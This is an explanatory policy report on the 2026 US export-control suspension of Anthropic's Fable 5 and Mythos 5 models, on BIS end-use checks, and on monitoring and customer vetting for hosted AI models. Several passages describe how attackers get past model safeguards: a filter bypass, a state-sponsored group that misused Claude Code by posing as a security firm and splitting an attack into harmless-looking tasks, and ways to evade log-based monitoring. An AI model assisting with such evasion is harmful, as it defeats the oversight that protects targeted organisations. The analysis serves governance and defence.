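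Anthropic, however, argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and involved minor flaws that were already known. When it later tested other models, including several weaker ones, many could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company said that no developer could prevent every bypass, and that recalling models for findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases.

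Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to act and that Anthropic left the models running. They disagree about what Anthropic knew at the time. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's source described an afternoon ultimatum without details. The refusal would look careless if officials had explained the evidence and offered time to fix the problem, but it is easier to defend if they gave only a conclusion and a deadline.

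The public evidence on the finding favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic chose and ran the comparison with other models, and Moussouris received the report from Anthropic.

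The comparison also addresses only part of the government's concern. It shows that people could get the same results elsewhere, but not how much more a determined attacker might have got from a more capable model. Anthropic replies that it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that the technique got only such requests past them.

An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level and so did not pose the same threat. That difference could justify treating Anthropic differently if officials feared what a worse bypass might release. It is a poor justification if they were worried about the results in Amazon's report, because models that remained on sale could produce the same results.

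The bypass doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5 either, because Mythos 5's selected users already had abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Restricting Mythos 5 makes more sense as a response to fears about who might obtain it through a partner. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass.

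Kessler later told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He did not explain how that assessment fitted with CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards.

### The two legal authorities

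Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries, such as China or Russia. The item does not have to be on the control list. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

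The main objection is that the order was too broad. The section it relied on is about the intelligence services of particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that section. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter also did not identify the military-intelligence uses that the models would support.

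The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence service might use a front company in Singapore, and that a developer that cannot identify its users cannot rule this out anywhere. That is a fair concern, but it applies to almost any powerful software sold online. Reading the section this way would turn a rule about a few countries' intelligence services into a general power over online services. The order also left a gap, because a US citizen could still query the models and pass the answers to a foreigner. Export law is poorly suited to closing that gap, since it regulates transfers to foreign persons.

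The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Under the statute, the government can impose an interim control by, for example, telling a person that they need a licence, which supports its choice of a letter.

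But the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Kessler acknowledged that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review but said none was required. His claim may be right for an ordinary is-informed letter under section 744.22, but it is much less convincing for a power that depends on an earlier interagency decision, unless the government had already identified such models as an emerging technology.

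Mayer Brown also points out that information counts as technology only if some other item depends on it, and Lutnick did not specify that item. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled weights, whereas the letter named the models themselves. The letter also treated remote access as a transfer, which is a disputed reading of the law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published code as protected speech. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text became public, found the general legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it extended to all remote access.

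Mayer Brown suggests a more tailored alternative, in which BIS could identify the technical characteristics that make a model dangerous and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know the threshold, and BIS would have to treat similar models alike. The control would still have the usual weaknesses of a list.

### A customer's lawsuit and Congress's questions

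A customer of Anthropic challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, sells drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its development team included Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking the court to cancel the order and saying it would also seek an injunction. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

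Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

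Anthropic did not join the suit. It needed the department's agreement to bring its models back and was preparing to go public, so it had strong reasons to negotiate. Any company that receives such a letter may make the same choice. If the government withdraws the restrictions once it gets what it wants, courts may rarely get to rule on whether a letter was legal.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asked whether the department had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what would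 persuade the department to lift the controls.

At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

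Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the arrangement. Because Kessler heads the licensing agency and described a penalty for staying out, the arrangement is only partly voluntary.

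OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The request may have been sensible, but it was harder to refuse because Anthropic's models were offline at the time.

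The November 2026 rule on remote computing did not settle the legal questions. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists no licence requirement for using a hosted model. With ECCN 4E091 gone, the Bureau also has no published threshold that developers could use to judge which models might prompt another letter.

### One developer answering for every user

An is-informed letter usually helps a supplier tell a dangerous transaction from harmless ones. A chipmaker that receives the name of a suspect factory can stop supplying it and continue selling to everyone else. The letter to Anthropic told the company that it needed a licence and divided users into US persons and foreign persons, whom Anthropic could not tell apart. It did not name a suspect user or describe suspicious requests, so it did not help the company find a foreign spy among hundreds of millions of users.

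The order thus made the developer responsible for everyone who might use its models, including people it had never dealt with. Legion knew which of its programmers were Canadian, and a university would know which of its students came from abroad. These deployers and employers could have sorted their own users by nationality far more easily than Anthropic, but the letter gave them no role. The licence requirement covered transfers by Anthropic, so they lost the service.

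The partial approval of 26 June was much closer to ordinary export control. The government named the organisations that could receive Mythos 5 and let each one give access to its foreign staff. Anthropic therefore had to identify about 100 organisations rather than check the nationality of everyone who worked there. Approving customers one by one was practical for Mythos 5, a specialised security tool with few customers, but it would have ruled out a general release of Fable 5.

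A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block certain cybersecurity requests from all users until it had repaired the filter. This would have protected against both domestic criminals and foreign intelligence officers, without Anthropic needing to know where users were born. But such an order would be a safety rule about how the product behaves, and export law doesn't clearly allow the government to impose one on domestic users. The government obtained something similar only by restricting transfers and then negotiating.

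The shutdown also affected people working to reduce the risk. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them. Several European politicians described the US power to cut off access as a "kill switch", and the R Street Institute expects fear of losing access to push other countries towards developing their own AI. They might also turn to open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off by letter once people have downloaded them.

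### Emergency power or statutory process

There is a good case for letting the government act fast. If someone finds a way to extract a dangerous ability from a public model, thousands of people could copy the technique within hours. A rule that takes months to write would come too late, and a public notice explaining the danger could help attackers. A temporary suspension of a hosted model can also be reversed, whereas the harm from misuse may be permanent. In June the models came back within three weeks with a new filter, after Anthropic had promised closer cooperation.

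Speed matters just as much before a developer publishes open weights, since a letter sent the day after would have little effect. The argument for acting quickly is weaker if an equally capable model is already available, because a suspension would then do little to hinder attackers but would still seriously disrupt users' work.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Days before the letter, Amodei called for such a power in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. His conditions were that an outside assessment found an unacceptable risk and that there were protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the shutdown, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

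The June order lacked most of those protections. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by two of the lawyers who had represented Legion, points out that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal. Lifting the controls also did not help other developers understand what the government would accept. Anthropic's existing feud with the administration added to the uncertainty because, even if the security concern was genuine, outsiders could not check whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

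A statute could correct this without giving up speed. Congress could allow an immediate suspension that expires after two weeks unless the government makes a written finding, which a judge could review in private if it contained secrets. The finding could identify the dangerous ability, compare it with what other available models can do, and state what repair would be enough. Under such a law, officials could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but they would have had to address Anthropic's comparison with other models by 26 June, the day they chose to restore only Mythos 5.

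Two weeks may be too short for a difficult technical evaluation, and an agency afraid of missing a real threat might extend every order. Developers could also design around published criteria, as they do with control lists. But Congress could leave officials some discretion over new kinds of danger and still require them to explain each decision to the developer. It would be harder to protect customers like Legion, which had no part in the negotiations and learned of the order only when the models stopped working.

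## Checking the end use after delivery

A licence requirement can stop a delivery, but it does little to control what a recipient does with the goods afterwards. A dairy that bought a freeze-dryer for yoghurt cultures could resell it to an army laboratory a year later. Governments therefore carry out end-use checks, in which an official visits the recipient to see whether it is genuine and is using the goods as declared.

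The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes two kinds of check. A pre-licence check takes place before shipment and helps BIS decide whether to trust a buyer named in a licence application. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, so the officer can also ask to see the item. Post-shipment verifications are far more common. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, and only 54 of them were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for every pre-licence check, so officials had to rely on documents and intelligence for nearly all applications.

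### From selection to rating

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), the work of the department's internal auditors, divides a check into five steps:

1. A specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, then proposes a check to a supervisor.
2. BIS tells the foreign company, its government or both, and arranges a date with the help of the US embassy.
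3. An officer visits the place where the item should be, tries to account for it and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the findings and recommends a rating, which the supervisor approves or changes.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist starts the follow-up.

Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the visits in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had only 11 of these officers and one analyst, in ten locations. Two agents travelled from the United States to cover other countries.

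| Rating | What it means | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The recipient uses the item in line with the licence and the export rules | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a breach, such as unauthorised use or diversion to someone else | BIS adds the parties to an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company could not be found or would not cooperate | BIS adds the parties to the watch list and may nominate them for the public Unverified List |

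A favourable rating covers only the party that the officer visited. The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025), a report on firearms exports, explains that a check on a freight forwarder may confirm that the forwarder passes goods on properly without establishing where they end up. Goods are often diverted through intermediaries. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. An officer who visited the first address on the shipping papers might learn little about such a scheme.

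GAO also found a conflict of interest. Where BIS has no officer, it may ask the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, to make the visit. That agency's main job is to promote US exports. Its staff may introduce an American gunmaker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect the same distributor, knowing that a bad result could end the sales they helped arrange.

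### Consequences for the recipient

BIS examines later licence applications more closely when they name a party on its internal watch list. After an unfavourable check, officials can also refuse applications, revoke licences or refer the case to investigators.

The Unverified List is public, and eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* requires a supplier to get a signed statement from a listed party before sending it an item that needs no licence. In the statement, the party declares the end use, end user and final country, promises not to put the item to a forbidden use, and agrees to cooperate with checks on any US item it has dealt in over the previous five years. Listed parties also lose the benefit of licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some controlled items without applying for a licence. BIS removes a party from the list once it has completed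 a check and is satisfied that the party is reliable.

BIS can add a recipient to the Unverified List merely because the recipient couldn't show an officer where an item went. This puts the burden of proof on the recipient, whereas under a catch-all clause it falls on BIS.

A company can end up on the Unverified List because of its own government. Officers need the host country's cooperation to visit, and China in particular has delayed or prevented visits. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes a stricter policy that BIS adopted in October 2022. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of adding it to the Entity List, its blacklist. A company that has done nothing wrong could therefore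 lose its American suppliers about four months after BIS first asks to visit. That is harsh on the company, but a government that could block checks without consequences would have little reason to allow them.

### The audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published two audits of the system in 2026. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, published in June, covers China and Hong Kong. The auditors checked all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for the two destinations in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 to see whether staff had carried them out, closed them on time and followed up on bad results. They did not assess whether BIS had chosen the right shipments.

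| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Per 100,000 exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 9.7 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 6.9 |

The number almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began in the same month as the 60-day policy. The threat of listing probably helped, though China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter.

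BIS had left 99 of the 642 verifications open for months or years. In 23 of them nobody had made the visit, so officials never checked on goods worth about $1.75 million. In most of the other 76, officers had made the visit, but specialists had not rated the results and submitted them for closure. BIS guidance allows ten days for a favourable result and five for an unfavourable one, but half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, BIS did not open investigative leads in five cases or put parties on the watch list in 13.

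BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case-management system cannot flag overdue verifications, so a supervisor has to open each record to find them. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The auditors replied that these checks are BIS's main way to verify that exported items are with the right parties.

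### What a low rate of checking means

The average rate over the five years was about 6.87 verifications per 100,000 exports. Suppose that BIS had selected exports at random and that one buyer received 100 shipments. The chance that BIS checked none of them would have been (1 − 0.0000687)^100, or about 99.3%, leaving a 0.7% chance of at least one check. The buyer would have needed about 10,000 shipments to face a 50% chance.

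A suspicious buyer's real chance of being checked was higher, because specialists look for risky shipments. In its reply to the other audit, BIS objected to comparing checks with total exports, since most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and others, such as farm produce, pose too little risk to justify a visit. If specialists could limit checks to the riskiest 1% of exports to China and Hong Kong, and all 100 of the buyer's shipments were in that group, the same 642 verifications would have about a 50% chance of including at least one of them.

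The low overall rate of checks shows that a buyer who looks ordinary is very unlikely to be checked, though not that known risks are overlooked. A competent weapons programme will try to look ordinary, so detecting one depends largely on how well the specialists can tell it from an ordinary buyer.

The evidence on how BIS selects its checks is discouraging. For the audit on Russia and Belarus, the auditors interviewed all eight specialists who selected them. Most did not say they used BIS's targeting priorities, and one had never heard of them. One specialist searched transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. They worked through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets, and none had assessed the risks in their region.

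### Results for Russia-related checks

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS began refusing licences for high-risk goods going to Russia and Belarus. Its specialists then concentrated on goods that might reach those two countries through others. The auditors found 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%).

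BIS reported that almost 20% of the checks were "non-favorable" and argued that this showed they were effective. The figure is right, but it includes unverified checks as well as unfavourable ones. Officers found signs of a breach in only 38 cases. In the other 94, they could not establish what had happened. That is a good reason to be cautious about the recipient, but it does not amount to detecting a violation.

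The auditors examined 157 of the 676 checks closely: all 132 with bad results and 25 favourable ones that they picked by judgement. For 111 of the 157, the central system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit, and for seven the specialists could not find any supporting documents at all. These proportions may not hold for all 676 checks, because the auditors had deliberately taken every bad result and few good ones. Their findings on follow-up are firmer, since they cover every bad result:

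- Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead.
- In 15 of the 94 unverified cases, BIS had not put the party on the watch list. In another 19, it did so only after the auditors asked.
- One party went on the watch list 706 days after BIS closed the check.
- Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to a place on the Unverified List. BIS failed to nominate one company that had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where its goods were supposedly going.

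A missed follow-up wastes the most expensive part of the process, which is sending someone abroad to check. BIS has already learned that something is wrong, but the next supplier to deal with that company may not hear about it.

### Why the ratings do not give a diversion rate

BIS chose shipments that already looked suspicious, so the unfavourable share of about 6% should be higher than it would be among exports generally. An unfavourable rating can also mean a breach other than diversion, such as using an item in a way the licence does not allow, so the figure does not measure how often foreign buyers divert sensitive goods.

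Other errors make the figure too low. Some of the unverified recipients had probably diverted their goods, since a company that has done so has reason to avoid a visit. A recipient with notice of a visit can also bring an item back for the day or move it afterwards. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors.

BIS could learn more by adding a small random sample to its targeted checks. If it visited 300 randomly chosen recipients of licensed exports and found no diversion, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, provided that the visits reliably detected diversion. BIS makes 1,840 checks a year, so it could manage this, though it would take officers away from more suspicious cases. The auditors made a related request, that BIS assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that an arbitrary target would encourage officers to rush.

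The State Department runs a separate programme called Blue Lantern for the military items it licenses. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that in fiscal 2025 the department began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries and closed more than 350. It rated 27% of the closed cases unfavourable.

In the arms checks, the most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, and in nine cases officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed. BIS would normally call such cases unverified, so the nearest BIS figure is the 20% for unfavourable and unverified checks together. The difference in unfavourable rates therefore doesn't mean that arms buyers are four or five times as dishonest as the recipients in the Russia-related checks. The regional results also vary widely from year to year. The unfavourable share in sub-Saharan Africa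 fell from 40% to 10%, but the region accounted for only about 7% of new checks, so a few cases could make a large difference.

### Monitoring a hosted model

Unlike an export control officer, the provider of a hosted AI model can examine every request, including those from customers who look ordinary, without needing a foreign government's permission.

A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows what such monitoring can achieve. In mid-September the company noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code, and later attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had told the model that they worked for a security firm, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and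 contacted the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic was too late to prevent all the harm, but ten days is very fast by the standards of export enforcement, where a specialist may be looking for shipments that left a year ago.

A provider that judges each request alone and then deletes it can easily miss misuse spread across tasks that look harmless separately. Anthropic gives this reason for a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it launched Fable 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps requests and answers for 30 days when customers use Fable 5 or models of similar ability. Consumer accounts already had retention, so the rule mainly affected businesses with "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider discards each exchange after processing it. Anthropic gives the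 example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. A single refused request may look ordinary, but hundreds of variations from one account are hard to mistake for ordinary use.

Thirty days is short compared with the five years of dealings that a party on the Unverified List must open to inspection. If a hospital discovers an intrusion three months after it happened, the provider may have no record of the attacker's requests unless its filters flagged them at the time. An attacker could also spread the work over several months. Keeping records longer would help in both cases, but the provider would then hold far more of its innocent customers' secrets.

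### The privacy cost

An export control officer who checks a delivered machine sees only that machine during a single visit, but a provider that keeps every exchange with its model may hold a law firm's advice to its clients, a bank's unpublished results and a drug company's safety reports. Anyone who broke into the provider's systems could steal these records, and a court could order the provider to hand them over.

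To limit the intrusion, Anthropic by default prevents its employees from reading the retained exchanges. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each instance. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that many businesses still found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. Rivals were also offering less intrusive monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI began testing a system that looks for misuse across related exchanges and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the text, according to *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026).

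Anthropic announced its own alternative in September. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business will be able to keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems will still search them for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The warnings will go to the customer's security staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must then find people to deal with the warnings.

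This seems a sensible arrangement for a large bank. Its main risks are a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen password, and its security team wants to catch both. The arrangement would work very badly for a front company, because the warning would go to the people responsible for the misuse. It would be like an export officer sending the inspection report to the recipient and keeping no copy. The arrangement therefore depends on the provider choosing its customers well. It may also mean that the provider does not legally "know" of a forbidden use, unless BIS could show that the provider set it up to avoid finding out.

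Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. By the company's own reasoning, it could not reliably detect misuse that those customers spread across sessions during that period. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that individual subscribers got no such concession and remain under the June policy. Large companies could bargain for privacy because Anthropic wanted their business. The result may happen to match the risk, since a bank is easier to identify than a person with an email address, but commercial pressure is not a reliable way to decide whom to watch.

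### What the logs leave out

A provider's log records what a user asked and what the model answered, but usually not what the user did next. Someone who owns a network and someone who is about to break into it might both ask for the same program to test it for weaknesses, and their logs could be identical. An export control officer, by contrast, can see a machine standing in a dairy but did not hear the buyer explain what it was really for.

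The log is more informative when the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions using other software. The model may run a command on a computer and receive the result, so the provider can see that an intrusion succeeded. But the record stops when the user copies the stolen files and closes the session.

A deployer can sometimes see evidence of the end use that the developer cannot. Suppose a deployer sells an engineering assistant built on a hosted model, and a customer asks it about corrosion-resistant valves. The developer sees a routine question, possibly sent under the deployer's account with nothing to identify the customer. The deployer can see that the customer registered last month, says it makes fertiliser and has stored drawings of a plant that does not look like a fertiliser plant. If the product also handles purchasing, the deployer may see which valves the customer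 ordered and where they went.

The developer, however, receives requests from all its deployers. If a customer divides its questions among six deployers, each sees only some of them, but the developer might notice that they fit together. To use both kinds of evidence, the companies would have to share information about customers, which would further reduce those customers' privacy.

The company that hosts the model for others may also be able to check how it is used. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who use Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock service must let AWS review their content but need not let AWS share it with Anthropic. This limits how many companies have the data, but AWS would not see requests that the same user sent through another cloud provider.

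| Who checks | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export control officer | The item and the premises on the day of the visit | Use before and after the visit |
| Developer of a hosted model | Requests and answers from many deployers, if it has access to the logs | The deployers' customers and what they do with the answers |
| Deployer | Its customers' accounts, files and conduct within its product | The same customers' use of other products |
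| Publisher of an open-weight model | Some downloads | All later copies, changes and uses |

### Models that nobody can inspect

None of this monitoring is possible once someone has downloaded a model's weights and runs them privately. The developer may know how many times people downloaded the files from its own site, but not how many copies they made or who has them now.

An official visit would not help much either. An officer who finds a freeze-dryer in the dairy knows that it is not in the army laboratory, but finding a copy of a model on the dairy's computer does not rule out an identical copy in the laboratory. If the dairy had deleted its records, the officer also could not tell what it had asked the model. The same is true of closed weights that a developer sends to a foreign customer under a licence, although the developer can require the customer by contract to keep logs and admit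 inspectors.

Officials can still inspect the hardware. A large model needs many advanced chips, and officials can count the chips in a data centre and ask who rents them. These inspections could expose a company that has sent chips to a forbidden customer, but officials cannot tell from the chips which models have run on them or for what purpose. The inspections would also miss a user who runs a smaller model on an ordinary computer.

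For open-weight models, people usually discover misuse from its effects, such as an intrusion or a fraudulent message. Investigators may work out who was responsible, but they may never learn which model the person used.

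## Customer checks and tiered access by AI developers and cloud providers

Monitoring detects misuse only after a customer has started using a model, so developers and cloud providers also check customers before giving them access. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks can cover who the customer is, whether the customer is qualified for the work, and what the customer will do with the product. A passport can show that an applicant is Maria Santos, but not that she is a trained virologist or that she wants to make a vaccine.

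Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and a person who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system need the answer. A filter that reads only the text must treat the two alike. It can look for clues earlier in the conversation, but the user wrote those too and could have lied about working at a hospital.

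Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs less than $2 per user and says that it mainly deters misuse and gives investigators a record to follow. A certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is better evidence of qualification, though a qualified scientist can also do harm. Purpose is the hardest to check in advance. A provider can only judge whether the declared purpose is plausible and then compare it with what the customer does. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) therefore argue for combining identity checks with monitoring. Monitoring can detect when a verified customer gradually turns to misuse, and the identity check helps show who was responsible.

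### Large purchases of computing power

Cloud providers can check customers who want to train their own powerful models. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that sell computing power for advanced AI development to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), they saw cloud computing as a chokepoint, much as money-laundering law treats banks. Heim and other colleagues later argued that cloud providers could act as intermediaries for regulators in four ways: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records of who uses computing power, verifying what customers say about their work, and enforcing rules by cutting customers off.

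The proposal suits training because a large training run is hard to overlook. If each rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. Few customers place such orders, and the provider has time to find out who they are. A customer could split the order among ten providers, but training would be less efficient because chips in different data centres exchange data slowly.

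Ansari points out that the same checks are much harder to apply to the use of a finished model, because requests are small, arrive in huge numbers and often come from other software. Customers can also get round a threshold based on training by fine-tuning an existing model, or by having a smaller model make many attempts at a problem and keeping the best. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough extra computation when answering. A cloud provider that checks only the largest training customers would miss both methods.

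In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an executive order from January 2021, and the reporting duty also relied on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal. This undercut the reporting duty, but the 2021 order supporting the identity checks remained in place.

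BIS's policy statement of May 2025 focused on the purpose of AI training rather than the customer's identity, which had been the focus of the 2024 proposal. It warned that suppliers may need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre will train an AI model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A US person who knowingly supports such training may also need a licence. The statement applied existing catch-all clauses and did not require data centres to identify every customer, so a careful front company could still rent chips without giving anyone the knowledge that would trigger a licence requirement. The November 2026 rule on AI chips partly filled this gap by requiring data centres to check their customers and the customers' owners.

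Even a well-designed scheme depends on the provider's cooperation. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing models in use, including monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But they worked only if the deployer cooperated and the user was not too skilled, and none was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

### Proposals for tiered access

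Tiered access gives verified users capabilities that a developer withholds from the general public. In Wybitul's version, the developer and outside experts first sort sensitive topics into categories and decide what proof each category requires. A classifier then assigns each answer the model produces to a category, and the system looks up the user's credentials. The system delivers the answer, records the exchange for review, or withholds the answer and shows the user which proof is missing. In biology, for example, anyone could read basic facts, users who had shown identification could get gene-editing protocols, and users with a biosafety certificate could ask about viral surface proteins.

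Requiring credentials could make it harder to obtain dangerous help by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. If a system refuses such questions by default, an attacker has to obtain credentials, and clever wording is not enough. The effect on honest users depends on which questions the developer already answers. They lose nothing, and some gain, if it requires proof only for questions it used to refuse, but they have to do extra work if it requires proof for questions it used to answer. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The overall burden seems small, but it would fall almost entirely on biologists, doctors and students.

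A certificate need not give its holder access to every category of information. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 test questions for AI models, divides biological information into three groups. Under this scheme, models should answer questions about ordinary biology for everyone, but share information such as general methods of virus engineering only with verified scientists. They should withhold the most dangerous information, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, even from most verified scientists, though they might make an exception for specially vetted safety testers. This is stricter than Wybitul's scheme, which is sensible because few vaccine researchers need an AI model to explain how to get round a pathogen supplier's controls.

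Feldman and colleagues would assign more of the checking to universities, hospitals and company laboratories, which already know their researchers and often have biosafety committees. Researchers would apply through their institution, which would confirm their role and approve the project. The company hosting the model would decide which institutions to trust, screen the model's outputs and watch for behaviour that did not fit the project. If a flu researcher generated a virus-like sequence, it would quickly pass review, but the same sequence from someone studying mitochondria (the parts of a cell that produce energy) would prompt a closer look. The scheme relies on institutions partly because current software cannot reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous.

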